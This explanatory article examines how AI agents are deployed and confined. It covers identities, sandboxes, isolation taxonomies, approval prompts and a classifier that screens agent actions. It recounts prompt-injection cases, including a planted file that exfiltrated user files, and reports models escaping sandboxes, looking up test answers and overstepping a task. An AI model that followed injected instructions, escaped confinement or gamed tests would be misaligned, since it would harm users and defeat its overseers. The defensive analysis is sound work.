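# How AI agents are deployed: user accounts, containers, virtual machines, desktops and browsers, and the risks of each

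## What an AI agent needs in order to act, and what limits it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, which other software carries out. Companies and individuals give agents work such as fixing a program, sorting a mailbox, filling in web forms or reconciling accounts. The same model can do this work in very different setups. One agent runs on a programmer's laptop with access to all of the programmer's files and logins. Another runs in a data centre, inside an isolated environment that is deleted when the conversation ends. A third controls the mouse and keyboard of a desktop rented for it.

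Each arrangement, or deployment shape, combines an identity (whose permissions the agent uses), a boundary (limits enforced by software outside the model) and an interface (the tools, command line, screen or browser through which the agent acts). Together, these determine what the agent could do, including much that its task doesn't require. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make the same point about identity in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which states that the privileges an organisation gives an agent "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

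### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer adds a harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the loop roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model's reply contains a structured request, which names a tool and gives its arguments.
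3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the tool's output added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a reply arrives with no tool request in it.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first calls the shell tool (the shell is the program that executes typed commands) with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the conversation. The model now has the file's contents and can request an edit. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

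In some agents, an incoming message or a timer can start the loop, so the agent may act while its owner is asleep. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four such systems, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent.

Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". Each action it requests must first go through ordinary software, which can refuse it. If the model could execute actions directly, the only place to limit them would be inside the model.

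### Three answers to "where does it run?"

An agent's model, harness and commands can each run on a different machine, so it is ambiguous to say that the agent "runs in the cloud" or "runs in a container" (an isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating-system core).

The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the harness may run there too. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a setup in which OpenAI hosts the harness, while commands run in a remote sandbox, in a container or on the customer's own laptop. In the setup described in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the customer's application runs the harness instead, and a sandbox handles only the files and commands.

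The place where commands run matters most for damage to files, but a boundary around that place does not automatically cover the rest of the agent's tools. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it explicitly hands over runs in the container, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. An operator can cut the container off from the network entirely and the agent's web search will still work, because the search runs outside the container. Similarly, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool but not to tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

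### Permissions that come with the place

Six terms from ordinary computing recur in every deployment.

- A process is a running program, with memory of its own that other processes cannot normally read.
- The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a process can open a file or a network connection only through a request to it, known as a system call.
- A user account is an identity to which the operating system attaches permissions.
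- A file permission is a rule that lets a given account read, change or execute a given file.
- An API key is a secret string that a program presents to an online service, which then grants the program whatever rights go with the key.
- A session cookie is a token that a website leaves in the browser after login, so that the site recognises the user on later visits without a password.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain that permissions are usually pictured as a table. Each row is a user or program that might want access, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with the resource. For example, Alice may read the password file and write to one document, while Bob may read the password file but not access Alice's document. In principle, every running program could have its own row. In practice, according to the paper,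 systems that attach access lists to resources give rows to broad identities such as user accounts, because administrators can keep track of people far more easily than programs that constantly start and stop.

An agent that Alice starts gets Alice's permissions. If its job is to tidy invoices, it can still read her private keys, as she can, even though nobody decided that it should. An agent's ambient authority is the permissions it has only because of where it runs, which nobody granted for the task.

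*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this authority goes unused. It recorded which system calls and files an agent and a person each used on the same tasks from OSWorld, a test set for agents that operate a desktop. The machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Both the agent and the person used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. Blocking the unused system calls makes the kernel harder to attack but does little to protect documents, because the remaining quarter is enough to delete a folder or send it somewhere. Hiding the files that the task doesn't need puts them out of the agent's reach.

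### Interface, permission, boundary

An action is available to an agent only if the interface exposes it (I), the identity has permission for it (P) and the boundary lets it through (B). Treat each letter as a set of actions, and the agent's action set is what the three have in common:

A = I ∩ P ∩ B

The letters are only for keeping track and are not an established notation in the field. In an invented example, an office asks an agent to summarise a folder of invoices. The agent has a file reader and a tool for web requests. It runs under an employee's account, and a network filter lets it contact only the firm's own services.

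| Action | I | P | B | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice in the folder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send mail through the firm's mail server, as the employee | no, there is no mail tool | yes | yes | no |
| Open the payroll file on the shared drive | yes | no, the account lacks the right | yes | no |
| Upload an invoice to a public website | yes | yes, the site takes anonymous uploads | no, the filter blocks it | no |

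An agent can act only if both its permissions and its boundaries allow the action. The kernel may enforce both on the same machine, but a permission applies to an identity wherever it is used, while a boundary applies to everything that runs in a particular environment, whatever identity it runs under.

The Inspect example shows that the definition of an action here has to include the route the agent takes. Fetching a web page through the shell and fetching it through a search tool count as two actions, and a boundary can block one and leave the other open.

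Which of the three sets limits an agent most depends on the deployment. OpenAI's hosted harness can run with no environment attached, which makes the built-in shell and file-patching tools unavailable. The agent is then limited mostly by its narrow I. Giving the same agent a shell adds only one tool to its list but expands I to nearly every program on the machine, so P and B then have to limit what it can do.

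### Why the set grows

The table above shows what the agent can access when it starts. Miller and colleagues object to access tables because a description of a security mechanism is incomplete until it specifies how access may change over time.

Suppose the invoice folder also holds an old script that contains an API key for the firm's cloud storage. The agent is allowed to read everything in the folder, including the key, so P now contains everything the key's owner may do as well as everything the employee may do. Suppose also that the network filter lets the agent contact the storage service, which will copy a file to any other customer's account on request. The agent still cannot contact an outsider directly, but it can have the service copy a file to an outsider's account without breaking any rule, so B now includes destinations the filter was meant to exclude.

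Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as access tokens. An attacker who got the model to read its own environment could have used the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers considered narrower tokens but decided against relying on them, because that meant guessing what a capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, they moved the tokens to where the model's code could not reach them.

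Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the other case. The company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved network destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the agent's workspace (the folder in which it may write) could get the agent to upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the API was an approved destination. Anthropic now describes such an egress allow-list as granting access to every function reachable at the listed addresses.

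The interface can also grow as the agent works. Agents of the OpenClaw type can install extensions from a public marketplace, and Pirch and colleagues note that an extension may bring its own programs with it. The risk therefore depends on every action available to the agent at any step, but a review of its initial tools, account rights and open addresses covers only the actions available at the start.

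### Who or what causes the harm

Anthropic sorts the risks to agents by origin, into user misuse, model misbehaviour and attack from outside.

Misuse can be malicious or careless. In one hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company machines. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call this kind of agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that does something for a person who could not have done it alone.

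Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It says that better models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around unwritten restrictions. An agent's available actions can be combined into long sequences that a weak model would never find, so switching to a stronger model can make a deployment riskier even if nothing else changes.

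Outside attackers can use conventional hacking against the harness or the network filter. They can also use prompt injection, an attack specific to agents, in which they plant instructions in material that the agent reads and the agent follows them. For example, an agent that monitors a mailbox might open a message, find a line among the ordinary text telling it to download a program from a certain address, and download it. This can happen because the agent's loop puts tool output into the same conversation as the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. In *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, OpenAI advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection.

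### Likelihood and blast radius

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of failure and the damage that could follow. The blast radius is the greatest damage an agent could do in a given deployment. By the company's account, training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius has grown with every new permission. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. That practice is hard to reconcile with the Australian guidance, from six agencies, which recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

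An enforced limit, such as a file permission or a network filter, removes actions from the set an agent can take. Safeguards that rely on a model (its training, its written instructions, or a second model that screens its actions) only make some actions less likely. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker with 100 adaptive attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases. The screening model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops about 83% of overeager actions. Human approval is also a probabilistic safeguard, because although the harness enforces the pause, users approved roughly 93% of the requests.

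Measures meant to make harmful actions less likely can fail outright, as they did in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. Screening had little to detect because the instruction came from the user and looked like ordinary work. A filter on outgoing traffic or a rule blocking the agent's access to the credentials file would have stopped the transfer, regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

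Enforced limits also fail when someone builds them wrongly or makes them too broad, as with Cowork's allow-list. Anthropic found that the parts it had written itself broke while the long-established ones held. Limits also can't separate good uses of a permitted action from harmful ones. An agent that answers mail must be allowed to send it, so a disastrous reply will get through as readily as a good one. Pirch and colleagues would design the system as though an attacker already controlled the model, which leaves the operator of a mail agent little choice but to withhold the right to send or restrict who can receive. Anthropic accepts the remaining risk so that the agent can do its work, and relies on the model's safeguards for whatever the limits must let through.

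## How published taxonomies sort agent deployments

Companies, a government institute and independent researchers have published schemes for classifying agents. These schemes serve different purposes, such as cataloguing products, planning safety tests or managing passwords, so most cover only part of what limits an agent. A deployment that fits one scheme may have no place in another.

### Sorting by product

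In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, to show researchers and policymakers who makes them and what the makers disclose about safety. They sorted the agents into three categories based on how people mainly operate them, and say these categories are not exhaustive.

- Chat applications with agentic tools (12 agents) include ChatGPT Agent, Manus AI and Claude Code.
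- Browser-based agents (5 agents) include Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers also put agents that run directly on a desktop or phone here.
- Enterprise workflow agents (13 agents) include Microsoft Copilot Studio. Businesses use these platforms to build automated processes.

Almost all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 of the 30 support MCP. They differ in how much they do unsupervised. Chat assistants tend to wait for the user after each turn, while browser agents usually continue until the task is finished. Many enterprise agents start on their own when an email arrives or a database changes.

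Developers document sandboxing or virtual machines (simulated computers with their own kernels) for only 9 of the 30 agents, mostly programmers' tools and browser agents. The researchers found no documented guardrails of any kind for nine agents. For 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms, developers describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing. The catalogue has eight safety fields for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries are blank. The researchers read public documents and did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented sandboxes. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

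The category names don't help fill these gaps. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code are both chat applications in this scheme, but ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, while Claude Code works on the user's own machine.

Anthropic sorts its own products into three patterns by what contains them. The patterns describe how the company built each product, and Anthropic doesn't present them as a classification of the whole field.

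| Pattern | Product | Where code runs | What the user must judge | What a failure could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral container | claude.ai | A container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | Nothing | That container |
| Human-in-the-loop sandbox | Claude Code | The user's machine, inside limits set by the operating system | Whether a shell command is safe | The local workspace |
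| Local virtual machine | Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | Nothing | The folder the user shares with it |

The column on what the user must judge explains much of the design. Anthropic expects programmers to understand the commands that need their approval in Claude Code. It doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval.

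### Grading the isolation

Two other schemes grade the barriers around a product, regardless of its type. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (7 August 2025) classifies the isolation of an agent under test along three axes.

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it.
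- Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet.

The axes are meant to help the person responsible for a test and the technical lead agree on protections for that test's risks. AISI's announcement gives no levels, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses an AISI label, T0.H2.N2, that evidently records a numbered level on each axis. The paper applies this label to operators who run untrusted code on infrastructure they trust.

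*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, divides isolation more finely, into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, the filesystem boundary, the network boundary, credential management, action governance (which operations the agent may perform with the access it has) and observability (what the logs record). Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The taxonomy is intended as a shared way to compare products that are all described as sandboxed. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates it to March 2026.

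| Score | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit |
| 1 | Cooperative | Code in the sandbox can ignore or get round the limit |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can reconfigure it |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session |
| 4 | Structural | The protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when there is no network device |

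A second score, from 0 to 3, records how fine-grained the control is, and a set of tags lists the systems a product runs on. Claude Code's strength scores are 3 for compute isolation, the filesystem and the network, 2 for action governance and observability, and 1 for credentials. It has no score for resource limits. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, gets a 4 for compute isolation but a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment.

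According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. By that rule, neither Claude Code nor E2B addresses it, although E2B has the highest possible score for isolating its code. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the taxonomy's scoring guide, says that strong lower layers can't provide the protections of the upper ones. To fill the gaps, georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer.

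The taxonomy is at version 1.0 and awaits community review. It covers 26 products, but TechRadar notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. TechRadar also notes that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as automatically replacing stolen credentials, or how quickly a person learns that something is wrong.

### Sorting by supervision and by identity

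AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents by how much they may do without a person. Its examples all concern scheduling a meeting.

| Scope | Agent's freedom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Reads and recommends, but changes nothing | Finds times when everyone is free |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepares changes, each of which a person must approve | Proposes a time and waits for approval before it sends invitations |
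| 3. Supervised agency | Starts when a person asks, then acts without further approval | Picks a time and sends the invitations |
| 4. Full agency | Starts by itself and runs continuously | Notices in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, then arranges it |

The purpose is to match security controls to the scope. AWS lists six areas of control, including identity, memory, logging and isolation, and recommends stricter measures in each as agency grows. An organisation therefore adds isolation after choosing a scope, and the scope is the same whether the scheduler runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

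In *An Identity Security taxonomy for Agentic AI*, Srinivas (2025) asks three questions on behalf of 1Password, which makes a password manager, because the company needed to know which credentials an agent would use and how to deliver them.

- How does the agent interact with other software? It may use a browser or programmatic means such as APIs and MCP.
- Where does it run? It may run on an endpoint, meaning a device such as a laptop, or remotely in a cloud.
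- On whose behalf does it run? It may serve an individual employee, the company internally or the company's outside customers.

This scheme comes closest to separating identity from interface. It does not cover boundaries, so a laptop counts as an endpoint whether the agent can read every file on it or only one folder. Srinivas assumes for simplicity that each agent uses either a browser or programmatic means, but acknowledges that an agent may use both.

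### Three deployments that are hard to place

The table compares how the schemes classify three agents: a coding agent on a laptop, an agent in a browser where the user has already logged in, and a hypothetical product that runs code in a virtual machine but controls the user's real desktop. Anthropic's Cowork partly resembles the hypothetical product because it runs code in a virtual machine, while its agent loop and locally installed connectors run on the host.

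| Scheme | Coding agent on a laptop | Browser agent in a logged-in session | Code in a virtual machine, control of the real desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Chat application | Chat or browser-based, depending on the product | Chat or browser-based |
| Anthropic | Human-in-the-loop sandbox, or none | None | Local virtual machine, for the code only |
| AISI | A level on each axis | A level on each axis, none for the login | Two different host levels |
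| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | Compute isolation of 3 or 1 | Scores that may miss the login | Compute isolation of 4 for code, 0 for the desktop |
| AWS | Scope 2 or 3 | Scope 2, 3 or a mixture | Scope 2 or 3 |
| Srinivas | Programmatic, endpoint, employee | Browser, endpoint or remote, employee | Programmatic for the code, no category for the desktop |

Even a coding agent can be hard to place, because users can change how it runs. Anthropic gives Claude Code as an example of a human-in-the-loop sandbox, but it also supplies a container configuration that lets programmers run the agent unattended. None of the three patterns fits that setup, because no human is in the loop and the container may run on the programmer's laptop instead of Anthropic's servers. AWS's scheme puts the same agent in scope 2 if it asks before every change and in scope 3 if the user turns those questions off. Srinivas's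 taxonomy clearly places it in one category, whether or not the programmer uses a sandbox.

In the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation because the kernel enforces the limits. But the taxonomy's scoring guide caps any layer at 1 if the sandbox has an escape hatch. Anthropic says that a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it, so a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt could get a command to run without the sandbox. Read literally, the guide's rule would lower the score to 1.

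AISI's three axes don't cover which accounts an agent is logged in to. Suppose an operator gives an agent one tool, a browser logged in to the user's email, and runs it in a well-isolated container whose network filter allows only the mail site. This setup could do well on all three axes, and the agent could still delete every message in the mailbox. The omission is sensible for AISI, whose tests are designed to keep sensitive resources out of the model's reach, but it matters when someone uses the axes to describe an agent working in a real account.

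The taxonomy's credential layer has a related gap, because it concerns what the agent can see. A browser that hides the session cookie from the model could score high on this layer even though every click uses the account that the cookie unlocks. The danger would show up only under action governance, where the scoring guide gives human approval a dash for "not addressed", on the grounds that the person supplies the control, not the sandbox. Two browser agents could therefore have identical fingerprints even if only one of them asks before it sends a message.

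Comet and ChatGPT Agent do similar work on websites, but Staufer and colleagues classify Comet as browser-based and ChatGPT Agent as a chat application. ChatGPT Agent is also hard to place in AWS's taxonomy. Scope 2 requires approval for every change, but ChatGPT Agent asks for approval only before sensitive steps such as a checkout.

The product that controls the real desktop exposes a different weakness in the taxonomy. It runs code inside a virtual machine but clicks the mouse outside it, so a single score has to ignore one of the two. The taxonomy combines products by taking the higher score at each layer, which makes sense when two protections apply to the same action. Here that rule would give compute isolation a 4, although the agent can bypass the virtual machine by opening a file on the desktop.

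In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) apply the opposite rule to a related question, what a test environment can prove about an AI system. They treat any claim about the system's deployment as only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. The same reasoning suits the mixed product. The claim that the agent can't reach the user's files requires both routes to be closed, so the open route makes the claim false.

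### Why accounts, containers and browsers are not rivals

Adding classes until every product has one would not repair these schemes, because the labels describe separate properties of a deployment. "Account" describes whose authority the agent uses, "container" describes what boundary surrounds it, and "browser" describes what interface it acts through. An agent that uses a browser inside a container and is logged in to an employee's mailbox fits all three labels, and its operator can change any one of these properties without changing the other two.

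- If the agent gets a mailbox of its own, the browser and container stay the same, but the employee's mail is out of its reach.
- If the browser moves out of the container and onto the employee's laptop, the mailbox is exactly as exposed as before, but files on the laptop may now be within reach.
- If a tool that only reads messages replaces the browser, the account still has the right to send mail, but the agent has no means of doing it.

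A case from August 2026 shows what can go wrong when an operator settles an agent's boundary but not its authority. In a post on agent security, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes a consumer's agent that was booking a gym class and found that the gym's booking service didn't check who owned a reservation. The agent cancelled a stranger's place without anyone asking it to. It had legitimate access to the booking service and had not escaped any confinement, so a stronger container would have made no difference. CoSAI recommends tying permission to a particular reservation as well as to the service. The missing check was on the gym's side, so the agent's operator could not have found the problem by inspecting the sandbox.

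*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the type of action an agent takes and the authority behind it as related but distinct. A mouse click is one of the simplest actions, but it can confirm the deletion of an account. A shell command combines many steps and usually gives the agent more direct power over files, but it is often easier to audit.

The three answers tend to be correlated. Srinivas observes that when an agent runs on someone's own device, that person is probably present, though not always, and that location affects whether the agent inherits the user's credentials. These patterns help in guessing how an undocumented deployment is set up, but asking is much more reliable, because an agent on a laptop can have its own restricted account and an agent in a remote browser can use its owner's full login.

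The three questions also leave out whether an agent waits for approval, whether it starts by itself and whether anyone would notice a mistake, because they only describe what the agent could do. AWS's scopes and the taxonomy's observability layer cover those points, so they remain useful alongside the questions. For products like the one that controls a desktop, each tool needs its own answers, because one answer for the whole product would bring back the ambiguity in the table.

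### The case for a short list

People may not use these taxonomies because they are so complex. Even Srinivas's modest scheme allows 12 combinations. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy allows 78,125 sets of strength scores, not counting granularity, and Singh and colleagues define 15 dimensions. A manager who has to approve an agent quickly will find it much easier to choose from three or four named options, and may choose better than someone who fills in a long form carelessly.

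A detailed form is also of little use if nobody has the information to complete it, and one filled in with guesses could look precise and mislead readers more than a plain label would. Staufer and colleagues found that more than half the safety entries they looked for were blank. TechRadar's author tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's models had escaped before they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that public disclosures supported few of the scores.

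Even short lists of categories are useful. Anthropic's developer documentation compares four isolation technologies by strength, overhead and complexity. It rates containers as "setup dependent", and rates virtual machines and gVisor as excellent "with correct setup". gVisor is a layer of software that handles a program's system calls so that fewer reach the host's kernel. METR's *hardening high risk evals*, a guide from an organisation that tests AI models, defines two levels, standard and strict. A researcher who needs more than strict allows must add a listed exception, for example for particular websites, a graphics processor or the model provider's own web search, which records how that test departs from the level.

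METR can keep its list short because it runs the system the names describe. Anthropic's three patterns work for the same reason, since each product comes with most of its other arrangements already made. The names become unreliable when people apply them to other systems. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three products that isolate code in small virtual machines with one that uses an ordinary container, counting how many of 14 kernel features associated with past exploits were reachable from inside each. The virtual machines exposed 7, 11 and 12, and the container exposed 11. Products with the same label can therefore differ a great deal. The counts don't mean that the container isolates code as well as the virtual machines do, because a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable and a virtual machine has its own kernel between the code and the host. The two researchers decline to combine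 their measurements into an overall ranking, because operators with different concerns would weigh them differently.

A short list is therefore a reasonable way to choose a deployment, provided that someone has documented the account, boundary and interface for each option. Those details are needed again whenever the deployment changes. For example, if an agent runs in a virtual machine and someone adds a desktop tool, the deployment is still called a virtual machine, but the tool gives the agent a way around the machine's boundary.

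## Agents that run in the user's own account

The simplest way to deploy a coding agent is to start it from a command line or code editor on a programmer's machine. The agent then has the programmer's permissions, so nobody has to create an account or issue a key, and it can use the project as the programmer left it. Some products put operating-system limits on the agent's commands. Without these limits, the main safeguards are prompts for the user to approve an action and, increasingly, a second model that approves actions in the user's place.

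### What the agent inherits

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, warns in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that coding agents run tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". On a programmer's laptop, those permissions usually cover much more than the project.

- Files: the agent can read and change almost anything in the user's home folder, including documents that have nothing to do with the task.
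- Keys: SSH keys, which log the user in to other machines, sit in a standard folder, and cloud keys often sit in another. Many projects also keep API tokens in a plain-text settings file.
- Signed-in tools: the command-line tools for cloud and code-hosting services usually store a login after the first use, so the agent only has to run them.
- Internal networks: if the laptop is connected to the office network, the agent can contact databases and dashboards that outsiders can't. Some of these may ask for no password, because their owners assume that anyone on the network is an employee.

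Removing the keys from a project folder blocks only one way for an agent to gain access. An agent that can't find a cloud key may still be able to run the cloud provider's own tool, which will use the user's stored login.

The agent can also affect what happens after it stops. A shell runs the commands in its start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal, so any command the agent adds to that file will run later, when nobody is watching the agent. This is partly why NVIDIA treats blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory.

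### Why the logs show the user

An operating system records which account performed an action, and an online service records whose key was used for a request. Neither usually records whether a person or a model chose the action. If an agent running in Alice's account deletes a folder on a shared drive, the drive's log will list the deletion under her name.

This leaves an investigator with little evidence. Anthropic points out that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The harness may keep its own transcript of the agent's tool calls, which could show what happened. But if the transcript is stored under Alice's account, the agent has permission to alter that too.

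The shared identity also makes it hard to revoke only the agent's access, because revoking Alice's key locks out Alice as well. Anthropic gives Cowork a separate token for each session, and revoking it does not affect the user's login. The company still considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user.

### The argument for approval prompts

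When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network.

1. The user sees each risky action before it happens.
2. The user can judge from the prompt whether the action is safe.
3. The user pays attention to every prompt.

If all three are true, a harmful action goes ahead only when the user knowingly accepts it. Otherwise, the prompt may not prevent any harmful actions.

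The first premise often fails because users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

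The second premise is more plausible for programmers, who can usually read shell commands, than for most people. But a prompt shows the command, and the harm may come from a program that the command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples from tests of Claude Code. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. Both commands matched the user's request, so someone reading only the command would have had no reason to refuse.

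Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood an agent mostly through what they could observe and review, such as its changes and logs, and were much less sure what it did out of their view. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

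Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier data. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They are more likely to reject the plans Claude presents, and turn down 39% of them.

In a controlled experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

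The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing approval prompts with its own product. But the testers did worse as the sessions went on, which would be expected from approval fatigue and isn't easily explained by either point.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to stop developers from approving its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may hear about more incidents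 and also approve more actions.

According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. In its coverage of Anthropic's research, The Decoder reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and it describes the increase in interruptions as small. Interrupting helps when an agent goes wrong gradually, for example by rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it is little use when a single command does the damage.

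### Code that ran before the first prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a folder before it starts work there. It used to read the project's settings before showing this prompt, and those settings could define a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point.

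An attacker could include a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, in a shared project. If a developer downloaded the project to review a proposed change and opened it in Claude Code, the command would run under the developer's own account before they saw the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Better training would not have prevented this, because the model made no decision.

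Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's settings. The fix still depends on the user's judgement, because a developer who accepts without looking at the settings can run a malicious hook. NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to change their own configuration files, even with the user's approval. One malicious settings file in a shared project can affect everyone who downloads the project.

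### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a language model (the classifier) sorts actions into safe and unsafe and handles most approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

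Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent requests an action.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by the user's narrow approval rules, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
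3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about the case and decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

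The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it. It also gives the classifier less information to judge by. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

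In Anthropic's published tests of this design, the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It let through 17% of overeager actions, meaning ones the user had not authorised. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first pass alone would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of benign ones, so Anthropic accepted more missed overeager actions to interrupt users far less often.

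In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Other tests have found very different miss rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the least favourable test, a stress test based on routine maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services.

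| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions it let through |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
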